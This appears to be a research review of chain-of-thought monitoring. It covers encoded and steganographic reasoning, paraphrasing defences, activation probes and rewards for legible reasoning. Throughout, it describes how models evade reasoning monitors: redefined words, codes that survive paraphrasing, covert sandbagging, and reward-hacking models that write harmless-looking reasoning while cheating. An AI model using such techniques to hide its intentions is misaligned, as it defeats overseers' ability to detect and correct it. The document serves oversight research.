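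One study tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on choices, ratings, exam questions and coding. The monitor, based on GPT-5, was told exactly which detail to look for. When the instruction was explicit, the monitor caught between 60% and 94% of the changes in behaviour, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. When the influence was implicit, the catch rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower on two of the four tasks and 11 points lower on a third. It differed little on coding, where the monitor caught nearly everything.

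In its reasoning, the model often gave only respectable grounds for its choice. A model might switch airlines after reading about the labour dispute, then attribute the switch to price or timing. Each word in that explanation has its usual meaning, so there is nothing to decode.

Well-meant instructions from a developer can make this worse. On the everyday choices, telling the model to focus on practical factors cut the monitor's catch rate from 16% to 5%. The irrelevant details still influenced the model, so the instruction seems to have removed only the written evidence of bias.

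The results also test the idea that models can't hide reasoning they need. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split some of the details into chains of facts that the model could connect only by reasoning in writing. Most of the models needed written reasoning once a chain had 6 links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only at 15. When the models had to write down the steps, the monitor's catch rate on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, which still left about half the cases undetected. A model can work out in writing that an airline has a poor labour record without writing that this decided its choice.

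On OpenAI's g-mean² measure, the implicit versions of the four tasks scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's own suite. The suites contain different tasks, so this gap proves little. The comparison between implicit and explicit versions is stronger evidence because the tasks and details were the same. It suggests that tests that tell a model to hide something, including those of Emmons and colleagues, can make monitoring look more reliable than it is. However, the monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out some of the evidence.

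### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's December 2025 results came from older models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding lower monitorability across most output lengths, even for monitors that saw both reasoning and actions. Astra's shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the drop.

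Differences in chain-of-thought length don't fully explain Astra's greater control over its wording. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

In OpenAI's tests of deliberate evasion, how well a monitor worked depended heavily on what it had access to. In one test, Astra had to carry out a harmful side task during a coding job. With a guide to the side task, it reliably evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but its success fell quickly once that reasoning exceeded about 10,000 tokens. Astra did much worse against close monitoring of its actions.

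Sandbagging is harder to catch because the actions may show only a failed attempt. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without revealing it, the model could do so undetected. OpenAI said it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model chose to sandbag covertly. In the 200-transcript example, these cases would be among the 20 that only the reasoning reveals.

OpenAI finds the mathematical side tasks somewhat reassuring because, if Astra can't disguise reasoning that it needs, the risk may be limited mostly to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes this with the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to record train times while leaving out the plot. A monitor would find these notes legible and accurate but miss the plan, as it would with the agent that leaves only its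 few incriminating steps unwritten.

### Changed meanings and changed tone

None of these experiments tested a monitor on a redefined word or a learned codebook. The disguised science questions came closest, because models described one subject in terms of another, but much of the original vocabulary survived. Karne and the study that Brodsky describes changed only tone. Duzan and Cooper Stickland changed how the prompt delivered an influence and left the model to word its own reasoning. Most of OpenAI's evaluations tested what monitors could learn from reasoning in the model's usual words.

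Different changes in wording are likely to need different remedies. Training a monitor on examples that vary in bluntness may teach it that "remove the records" can be as serious as "destroy the records", but it won't teach it that "archive" means "delete" in a particular company's glossary. Giving the monitor the glossary would help with that, but not with an intention the model never writes down.

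A tester could separate the effects of tone and vocabulary by writing the same harmful plan in four versions, blunt and mild, each in ordinary and in redefined words. Harmless plans would need the same four versions. Otherwise, a monitor could score well by treating every unfamiliar word as suspicious, much as Karne's guard did with indirect wording before it was given harmless examples.

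## Paraphrasing as a test and a defence

If a monitor can't decode a model's private wording, the developer can try to stop the model from relying on it. One way is to have a separate model, called a paraphraser, rewrite the reasoning in different words while keeping its apparent meaning. When the first model has to continue from the rewritten text, it loses any information it had stored in its exact phrasing, and any performance that depended on that information.

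### How rewriting interrupts a code

In the fullest version, the reasoning model writes a passage and pauses. The paraphraser rewrites the passage, and the developer replaces the original with the rewrite. The reasoning model reads the rewrite as though it were its own text, writes the next passage and pauses again.

Suppose a model keeps track of a coin by writing "big" for heads and "large" for tails in text about something else. The two words mean the same thing, so a paraphraser can use either one regardless of which the model wrote. The model can then no longer recover the state of the coin from the text. If it writes "heads" instead, it still can, because the paraphraser preserves that fact.

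A developer can test whether a model relies on the exact wording of its reasoning by giving it the same problems with and without paraphrasing that reasoning, then comparing the scores. A lower score with paraphrasing suggests that it does. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) cites work from the same year by Lanham and colleagues, who found that models solving maths and logic problems were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning.

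In deployment, the developer paraphrases every chain of thought before the model can use it, which can remove a code that nobody has noticed. The developer can also paraphrase during training, so that the model is rewarded for what it produces from the rewritten text. A code that paraphrasing destroys then doesn't help the model get reward, but over a long training run the model may find one that survives.

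The paraphraser also has to rewrite the text often, because the model reads its own original wording between rewrites. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that a model could reason in coded language through a long passage and then state the result in plain language. The paraphraser would scramble the coded steps but preserve the conclusion. For example, an agent might use coded language to work out which records to destroy, and then write "start with folder 12".

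### What happens to a redefined word

Suppose the agent whose glossary defines "archive" as "delete permanently" writes "Next I'll archive the customer records." The result of paraphrasing this depends on whether the paraphraser has the glossary and what it does with the word.

| The paraphraser | Rewritten sentence | What the agent can take from it | What a monitor without the glossary takes from it |
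|---|---|---|---|
| Has no glossary and picks a synonym | "I'll move the customer records into storage next" | Probably storage, unless it works out what it meant | Storage |
| Has no glossary and keeps the term | "The next step is to archive our customers' records" | Deletion | Storage |
| Has the glossary and translates | "Next I'll permanently delete the customer records" | Deletion | Deletion |
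| Has the glossary and keeps the defined term | "The next step is to archive our customers' records" | Deletion | Storage |

In the first case, paraphrasing breaks the code but gives the monitor no new information. It would also disrupt an honest agent, which might store records that its user had properly asked it to delete. The glossary also remains in the agent's context, so the agent can use "archive" to mean "delete" again in the next passage.

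In the second and fourth cases, the paraphraser copies the word and its private meaning through. This seems likely in practice, because a paraphraser told to preserve all the information in a text has good reason to leave technical terms alone, as a careful editor would. The coin letters from the word-penalty experiment would probably survive as well, because "L" and "R" have no synonyms. Only the third case helps the monitor, because there the paraphraser translates the word.

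A little information theory shows why synonyms and redefined words behave so differently. Let M be the hidden message, A the apparent meaning of the model's text, and W′ the rewritten wording. An ideal paraphraser looks only at A when it chooses W′, so

I(M; W′) ≤ I(M; A)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. With "big" and "large", the apparent meaning is the same whichever way the coin lies. The right-hand side is zero and nothing gets through. But if the agent writes "archive" when it intends to delete and "retain" when it intends to keep, the apparent meanings differ, and even a perfect rewrite can preserve the whole distinction.

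The agent may not be able to use the paraphrased reasoning, because a model that has learned a private meaning for one word may not extend it to a paraphrase such as "move into storage". The Qwen experiments on redefinition suggest that it often wouldn't, since ordinary usage in a later sentence was enough to undo a definition. A paraphraser that substitutes ordinary synonyms might have a similar effect, but none of the paraphrasing experiments here tested a word redefined in the prompt.

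### Measuring what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt needed a model that actually used a code, so they trained one. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only indirectly, through a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model first had to work out which of 18 elections the biography referred to.

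Models that answered directly agreed with the user 54% of the time. Others learned from 2,000 examples to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year, and they agreed 80% of the time. Models that opened with one of the same sentences chosen at random did no better than those that answered directly, so the extra words alone didn't explain the gain.

This is steganographic reasoning with a single hidden step. Two of the six training runs failed to learn to use the code accurately, even though it was spelled out in every example. This fits the later finding that hidden reasoning is hard to learn.

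To test the defence, Roger and Greenblatt didn't rely on what models could learn. They built six encoding schemes themselves, using programs that could call language models. Each scheme hid a random message in an answer, a weaker model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. Another model judged whether the answer was still any good. They estimated the hidden capacity as

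C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. The formula subtracts what remains uncertain after decoding from what the message contained. If a 4-bit message has 16 possible values and the decoder is only guessing, f is 1/16 and C comes to zero. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message one time in 20, C is about 1.2 bits per answer.

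In the second example, most answers give away nothing but an occasional one gives away everything, which can't be seen from the average. The formula also underestimates the true capacity because it counts a partly garbled message as a total loss, though two other estimates gave similar results.

Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, the figure was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Roger and Greenblatt also tried telling the paraphraser which question the text was answering, so that it could drop irrelevant details.

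Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit past the paraphraser. One of them used invented names and acronyms. The paraphraser couldn't always distinguish real acronyms from invented ones, so it sometimes copied unfamiliar ones unchanged, much as it might copy "archive".

Such leaks can be large. Suppose that the decoder and the paraphraser each recognise the hidden string with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, which gives a capacity of roughly

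n·q·(1 − q)

If q is 0.9, a 30-bit string leaks 2.7 bits on average and a 300-bit string leaks 27. A paraphraser that rarely fails can therefore still leak a lot of information if each failure leaks many bits. To limit this, Roger and Greenblatt added a check that penalises suspicious-looking answers. Adapting the acronym scheme to that check reduced its capacity to about 2 bits per answer.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

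At 3 bits per kilobyte (about 1,000 characters), 10 kilobytes of paraphrased reasoning could carry 30 bits, enough to pick one message from a list of about a billion that the writer and reader had agreed on beforehand. A 30,000-word chain of thought, at six characters per word, could carry 540 bits, about as much as a 67-character sentence in plain text.

This may be far too much for collusion between agents, because a single bit can mean "now". Agents would need many more bits to communicate a complicated plan with no prearranged list, so the safe limit depends on what the message is for.

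Calculating in coded text is much harder at this rate. Tracking a coin takes one bit per flip, so the model would need about 330 characters of innocent text for each flip. In the shell game with five cups, the ball's position takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so each move would need about 770 characters. If the developer also rewrites the text in short passages, each intermediate result has to survive a rewrite before the model can use it in the next step.

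These figures describe six hand-built schemes and language models from 2023. Roger and Greenblatt say the limit could be wrong in either direction. Their programs could run long calculations and share secret settings, which a model reasoning by itself might not manage. But after long training, a model might exploit irregularities of language that no human designer would think of.

They expect paraphrasing to become less reliable as the capability gap between the reasoning model and the paraphraser widens. A weak paraphraser may detect that a choice could carry information but be unable to produce an alternative, as with a large prime number in cryptography. It may also be unable to identify which parts of the text it can safely change. Two lines of a program can sometimes be swapped without any effect, for example, but confirming this may require a thorough knowledge of the code. Software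 agents produce a lot of text that is hard to paraphrase for this reason.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that if the developer uses a copy of the reasoning model as a stronger paraphraser, the copy might also be misaligned and collude with the original.

### Testing Claude's reasoning

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) used paraphrasing to test whether reinforcement learning had taught an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model, to store information in the phrasing or layout of its reasoning.

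Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on maths problems. Roger then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had only been pretrained, to write reasoning like the paraphrases, and another to write reasoning like the originals. If the original wording had helped solve the problems in ways beyond its plain meaning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer of them.

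The two copies did almost equally well on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Their accuracies differed by about 1.4 percentage points, based on Roger's later estimate that five times the difference was about 7 points. Each accuracy had a standard error of about 1 point. Without any reasoning, accuracy was over 50 points lower.

A small difference doesn't prove that the code was small, since the paraphraser may have removed only part of it. Roger thought it had surely broken at least a fifth of the link between wording and later content, and therefore reasoned that

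contribution of encoded reasoning ≤ 1.4 ÷ 0.2 = 7 points

On this estimate, encoded reasoning would account for at most about a seventh of what the model gained by reasoning. Roger said that a 5-point difference in a future model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, encoded reasoning could then account for up to 25 points, around half of the total gain.

The bound assumes that removing a fifth of a code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. A code that repeats each hidden value in several places could lose a fifth of its marks and still work perfectly. The estimate of a fifth is also a judgement from reading the paraphrases, not a measurement. With a standard error of about 1 point on each accuracy, the true difference could plausibly be 3 points, which would raise the bound to 15 points. Roger notes that the comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both copies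 answered the same questions. Roger calls the argument a rough sketch, but it does make a large contribution from hidden wording look unlikely on these problems.

Several variations supported the same conclusion. Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but they did about as well learning from paraphrases as from originals. A model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so extra processing time couldn't replace the reasoning. Paraphrasing in chunks gave slightly worse results than paraphrasing whole texts. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Roger discarded the whole-text paraphrases that differed most in length from their originals but didn't filter the chunks this way.

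Deleting words at random was less informative, because missing words make any text harder to learn from. Accuracy fell slightly when 5% of the words were missing and much further at 20%, but it fell about as much for paraphrased text as for the originals.

### Two ways for the test to mislead

A reader of Roger's post objected that a paraphraser may replace one pattern with another just as regular. If the model always wrote an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turned every numbered list into bullet points, the bullet points would predict the equation, and the new model could learn that pattern instead. Roger had tried to prevent this with standard formatting rules and some randomness in the paraphraser's choices, but agreed that nobody knew how much regularity was left.

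Another reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share habits with its successor and preserve them. Roger thought this unlikely but wanted to see other paraphrasers tried. (A smaller Claude model was hard to persuade to paraphrase long texts at all.)

Critics also objected to the choice of maths, because the model had little reason to hide its work there and plenty of room to write it out. Roger answered that developers do a lot of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, so a code that arose because English is wordy should appear there early. The experiment is evidence against such a code, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a monitor penalises the reasoning or a length limit forces the model to be brief.

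*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that neither outcome of this test is easy to interpret. If both copies do equally well, the code may have survived the paraphrasing, or the base model may not have learned it from a limited number of examples. The second explanation is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since the copy trained on the original text performed almost as well as the model that wrote it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have dropped legitimate steps, or the new style may be harder to learn.

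When that paper was written in 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. It has since used the same method on a much newer model, Mythos. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Anthropic's system card reports that the base model performed similarly whether it learned from the original reasoning or from a paraphrased version. The objections to the 2025 experiment apply to this one too.

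### Rewriting while the model reasons

A more direct approach would be to rewrite Claude's reasoning as Claude produces it. Roger tried this in an exploratory test, but the results were less favourable because the interruptions seemed to distract the model. Asking Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without rewriting them, alone lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%.

A drop like that is not evidence of a code, since the wording was still the model's own. But it makes the test hard to use, because unless the developer knows how much the interruptions alone reduce performance, any loss from the rewriting could be due to the same distraction. Repeated paraphrasing can also make the reasoning worse for reasons unrelated to hidden information, because the model partly imitates the paraphrased text in each new passage and the paraphraser then rewrites the imitation.

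Roger and a reader discussed two possible fixes. The first was to train the model on reasoning divided into blocks, without paraphrasing, and then switch the paraphraser on. The model would already be used to the blocks, so a further drop in performance would be stronger evidence of coded reasoning. The second was to include paraphrased blocks in that training, so the model would also be used to the rewritten style. But the model could then learn a paraphrased version of its code, which brings back the first reader's objection.

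### Training with a paraphraser in the loop

Schulz, whose safety argument needs a monitor to recognise any dangerous reasoning, suggests that paraphrasing during training could also limit language drift. The paraphraser stays fixed while the reasoning model trains, so if the reasoning drifts into a private dialect, the paraphraser will start to misinterpret it and pass on the wrong content. The reasoning model then gets more answers wrong and receives less reward, so training pushes it to keep using words the paraphraser can interpret.

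Paraphrasing can also favour codes that survive it. Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues (2024) systematically tested many paraphrasers, and that two models explicitly taught to get hidden messages past a paraphraser could still succeed with enough training. Because the models were trained directly to send hidden messages, and not to hide their reasoning, the result shows that evasion is possible when a developer rewards it, but not how often ordinary training would lead to it.

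One of Schulz's proposals is to train without a paraphraser and add one only at deployment. If performance doesn't drop, that gives some confidence that the model doesn't depend on a code. If training without a paraphraser does produce a code, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another that is as different from it as possible.

Suppose a model is trained with paraphraser A but not paraphraser B, and its code survives A with probability a and B with probability b. The model's reward depends on a, so training pushes a upwards but puts no direct pressure on b. If the code relies on a quirk of A, such as words A never changes, b should stay low.

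But the two paraphrasers both have to keep the apparent meaning, so a code carried by meaning would pass through either of them. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the choice of reasoning steps survived ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by particular words. A paraphraser told about the strategy removed much of the hidden information.

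Switching between paraphrasers should therefore work best against codes in wording and layout, and worst against redefined words that every paraphraser copies. Schulz notes that few training techniques of this kind have been tested empirically.

A related design, which Schulz credits to Kokotajlo, divides the work between two models. One reads the question and writes the reasoning. A fixed paraphraser produces several versions of that reasoning, and the other model answers the question after reading one of them. The writer can't predict which version the reader will get, so phrasing is an unreliable way to pass information. However, both models are trained on the same reward, so in principle they could still learn the same private meaning for a word that appears in every version.

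### Training a paraphraser to translate

Ordinary paraphrasing protects the monitor by taking information away from the reasoning model. A paraphraser could instead give the information to the monitor. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports an experiment on this with the coin task. It trained one model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The measure of how much the text concealed was

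gap = 1 − (accuracy gained by a model without the codebook) / (accuracy gained by the model with it)

where each gain comes from reading the coded reasoning before answering. The model that knew the code gained 52 percentage points. A model that had trained on the same task without the code gained only about 4, for a gap of 0.92.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model as a paraphraser. Its reward rose when its rewrites narrowed the gap and fell when they changed the answer of the model that knew the code. Without this penalty, the paraphraser could close the gap by destroying the information for both models. The trained paraphraser made the text much more useful to the model without the codebook and nearly eliminated the gap. Another paraphraser, trained only to preserve answers and do well on the task, did not.

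For redefined words and learned codebooks, this is a more promising approach than asking for different wording. But the developer needs tasks with known answers on which the model already uses the code. The final score also doesn't show how the paraphraser succeeded. It might have learned what "Sun" meant, or worked out where the coin ended up and written that down plainly. If the reasoning contained a harmful plan, a developer would want the individual steps translated as well.

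### Costs in accuracy, money and time

How much paraphrasing lowers performance depends on the kind of text. Roger and Greenblatt found that it did little harm to maths reasoning. The paraphraser was a weaker model than GPT-4, but its rewrites kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage and did better than new solutions the same model wrote after seeing GPT-4's final answer. On a more varied set of instructions, paraphrasing lowered the quality score by 8%. They expected larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

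More recent results also vary. Zhou and May found that ordinary paraphrasing changed answer accuracy by no more than about 1% on open models from 2026. Removing written reasoning, the only complete alternative, lowered accuracy on science and maths questions by between 20 and 43 percentage points for three of those models.

The losses can be much greater when a model has to learn from the paraphrased text. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one model learned maths from another's outputs and also picked up the other model's preference for a particular animal, although the outputs had no apparent connection to that preference. The researchers tried several kinds of paraphrasing to block the preference while preserving what the model learned about maths.

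| What they paraphrased | Preference after training | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| The prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| The outputs, in chunks of about 1,400 characters | 11% | 73% |
| The outputs, each in a single pass | 5% | 53% |

Methods that removed more of the preference also tended to remove more mathematical skill. The researchers think that paraphrasing overwrote some of the first model's ways of solving problems. Single-pass paraphrasing also shortened the text, which made the loss worse. A fall in accuracy after such training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a code was present. These figures don't show how well the methods would remove a code, because an animal preference isn't encoded reasoning.

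Roger and Greenblatt estimated from OpenAI's October 2023 prices and speeds that paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time. The delay is larger because the paraphraser has to finish before the reasoning model can continue. A paraphraser that writes s times as fast as the reasoning model adds about 1/s to the total time, so one that is ten times as fast would add about 10%. The reasoning model also has to read each rewritten passage, and an agent that works for hours might pause thousands of times.

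A developer who can't accept the delay could paraphrase only a random sample of runs and compare their success rate with the rest. This would reveal a widely used code, but reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 78% would take roughly 6,400 runs in each group. A code used in one run out of a thousand would barely change the average. In every run outside the sample, the model would also still be reading its own words.

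## Reading activations and training for readable reasoning

Instead of paraphrasing the words that a model reads back, a developer can look for their meaning in the model's internal activations. If an agent writes "archive" when it is about to delete records, its activations should differ from those when it is about to store them. A developer can also train the model so that its reasoning better predicts what it will do. Neither approach requires a list of suspicious words.

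### Probes and the logit lens

As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. Probes work on these numbers. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation at one layer. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for examples of some behaviour and low for others. *Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), for example, builds a deception probe by having a model give a true or a false statement, asking whether it responded truthfully, and comparing its activations at the word "Yes" in the two cases. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reports that probes based on similarly simple pairs predicted when models with a deliberately planted trigger would misbehave, with AUROC scores above 99%.

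A probe can only detect what someone has trained it to detect. The logit lens is more open-ended. Normally, a model converts only its last layer's activation into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W·norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The method requires no labelled examples or codebook.

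### Recovering English from a cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested whether the logit lens could decode a model's reasoning without a key. They trained an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to answer in English but reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". The training data was the model's own reasoning on about 85,500 ordinary requests, converted to the cipher. The researchers had first tried prompting, but none of the open models they tested could reason coherently in ROT-13 that way.

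They then asked the model 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. To find the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, it had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly, and its enciphered reasoning usually named the right person and state.

As the model wrote each enciphered word, its later-middle layers often contained the English word, with the best match around layer 58 of 80. The model seems to have kept working in English through most of its layers and converted the result to ROT-13 near the end. Fang and Marks compare this to multilingual models, whose middle layers tend to represent other languages in a way that resembles the dominant one.

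They also automated the decoding. A program took the most likely token from layer 58 at each position and dropped repeated words, and a small language model turned the result into a readable paragraph. A larger model then compared the paragraph with the true reasoning and rated their similarity from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging several nearby layers hardly helped, but discarding low-confidence tokens helped considerably.

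One filtered transcript contains the words "figure out who president was 190 early 190 s ents like Roosevelt". The model had been working out who was president in 1905. The transcript keeps the gist but loses the last digit of the year. ROT-13 doesn't change digits, so in this case a reader could get the year from the original text. A loss like this would matter more if a monitor needed an exact file name.

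The decoding used some outside knowledge. Fang and Marks knew which layer worked best because they had compared every layer's output with the true English. A developer without the English would have to pick the layer whose output made the most sense. That would probably have been easy here, since layer 40 gave mostly fragments. The small model that tidied the transcript could also guess missing words, and questions about famous people make guessing easier.

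Probes can be used to look for one subject without decoding everything. Fang and Marks recorded the activations produced by a plain English name, such as "Sally Ride", and compared them with the model's activations as it reasoned in the cipher. The similarity peaked where the enciphered text was about that person, most clearly around layer 20. A developer might search for "delete" in the same way.

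### Why ROT-13 may be an easy case

The model was trained on its own English reasoning in a different spelling, and the researchers adjusted only a small part of its weights, so the simplest solution was to keep reasoning in English and add a conversion step. Fang and Marks warn that a code that arises during reinforcement learning may be more complicated and may not map neatly onto English. The logit lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary, so it can't correctly translate "marinade" if a model uses the word for something that has no English name.

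The lens may not reveal the meaning of a redefined word, because it estimates what the model is about to write, and an agent that follows a glossary is about to write "archive". If the agent thinks of deletion first and then looks up the company's term, "delete" might appear in an earlier layer. But if the agent retrieves the new meaning only when it reads "archive" back, the lens could show "archive" at every layer. Fang and Marks's experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because a ROT-13 word has no other everyday meaning.

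*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) comes closer to the case of an avoided word because it examines models trained not to say a particular word. Probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly from the activations, but the same trained models appeared in both the probes' training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the model rather than the word. The researchers therefore also subtracted the original model's average activation from the trained model's and applied the logit lens to the difference, which also revealed traces of the hidden word. A developer can do the same if it still has a version of the model from before the habit developed.

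### Probes on reasoning that misleads a monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested probes on models that, unlike Fang and Marks's, had an incentive to mislead. Using open models in two settings, it reproduced OpenAI's finding that models trained against a monitor learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while they go on cheating. The first setting was MBPP, a set of basic Python problems that the model could solve honestly. In the second, Largest Island, cheating was the only way to earn the reward.

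Linear probes on activations at the reasoning tokens kept a high recall after the models had learned to evade the text monitor. Cheating also made the activations during the reasoning less closely related to those during the answer. Developers might be able to use this change as a warning sign without knowing what the cheat was.

A probe's high recall means little without its false positive rate. A model that has learned to fool a monitor may also write in a distinctive, bland style, and a probe could detect that style instead of the plan to cheat. The probe would then work in the setting where the developer trained it and fail elsewhere. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of hidden cheating, which a developer usually has only for known cheats.

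A probe can depend on revealing words almost as much as a text monitor does. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, then removed text that gave the behaviour away, such as revealing remarks in the reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to misbehave without ever mentioning it, a sandbagging probe scored 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 when it had the revealing text.

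These findings don't necessarily conflict with the ICML results. A model that plans a particular cheat may have to represent it internally to carry it out, whereas a model that has learned to do poor work habitually may not need to represent anything a probe would detect as sandbagging. If so, probes would be least useful for sandbagging, where monitors most need help because the model's actions also provide little evidence.

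Probes can still be a useful addition. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested them on nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning, such as predicting its next action. The probes often beat prompted language models on data unlike the probes' training data. A method based on word frequencies often did too, so a probe can do better than a language model without finding anything hidden from the text.

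### Reasoning can degrade without a penalty

Activation reading has to work with whatever reasoning a model has learned to write. A developer can instead try to change what the model learns to write. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough, because flaws in the rest of the reward can also make the reasoning misleading.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that conflicted with their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write as much as three times the limit while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

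A penalty on the output can have a similar effect. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, training also reinforces that reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that outcome-based reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor rather than harder, apparently because the model settles into a narrower set of patterns. The gains were negligible on excessively hard tasks, and training with longer texts sometimes reduced them even as performance improved.

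### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, proposes a reward for the connection between reasoning and output. For a prompt x, the model writes 16 chains of thought z₁ to z₁₆, each followed by an output. The developer then calculates how likely output yᵢ was after its own reasoning, compared with its average likelihood after all 16:

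Iᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(yᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

The value is positive when a chain of thought makes its own output more predictable than the other sampled reasoning does. On average, it gives a lower estimate of the mutual information between reasoning and output. The researchers divide it by the output's length, rescale and cap it, then add it to the task reward. The calculation doesn't need labelled examples of misbehaviour or a monitor.

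Suppose an agent might keep or delete some records, and the developer draws four samples instead of 16. In one sample, the agent deletes the records. The table gives the value of I for four things the agent could have written beforehand, assuming in each case that the average probability of this deletion over the four samples is 0.3.

| What the agent wrote | Probability of deletion after this text | Value of I |
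|---|---|---|
| "I'll delete the records" | 0.8 | log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98 |
| "I'll deal with the records" | 0.3 | log(0.3 / 0.3) = 0 |
| "I'll keep the records" | 0.1 | log(0.1 / 0.3) = −1.10 |
| "I'll archive the records", where "archive" means "delete" only to the agent | 0.8 | log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98 |

The reward discourages reasoning that omits the deletion or contradicts it, which is how the models with flawed rewards misled their monitors. But it gives the private use of "archive" the same score as a plain statement of the deletion, because every probability in the formula comes from the model itself.

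The reward also depends on variety among the samples. An agent that always deleted the records, whatever it had written, would have a value of zero and would gain nothing by disclosing its plan.

### Results in coding, mathematics and Lean

Anwar and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters in three settings, each with a loophole. In the coding setting, MBPP, the model saw two tests and could pass them with a solution that failed a third, hidden test. In the mathematics setting, the checker accepted either the right answer or any negative number. In the third setting, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the reward if the result compiled, even if it was a trivial statement unrelated to the original. To make sure the models found the first two loopholes, the researchers trained the coding model on some examples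 of cheating and put hints in the mathematics prompt.

The reasoning became misleading in mathematics and Lean even when the model was trained on the task reward alone. The model would work through a problem with correct intermediate steps, then give an output that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made this worse. In coding, that reward reduced cheating for about 400 training steps, until the model learned to mislead the monitor and went back to cheating.

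When the researchers also added the mutual-information reward, the monitor stayed accurate in coding and mathematics. It did about as well as when they used the true labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict. The coding model stopped cheating, and the mathematics model never started. In Lean, cheating fell but remained substantial.

The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility. The table gives the coverage scores.

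| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

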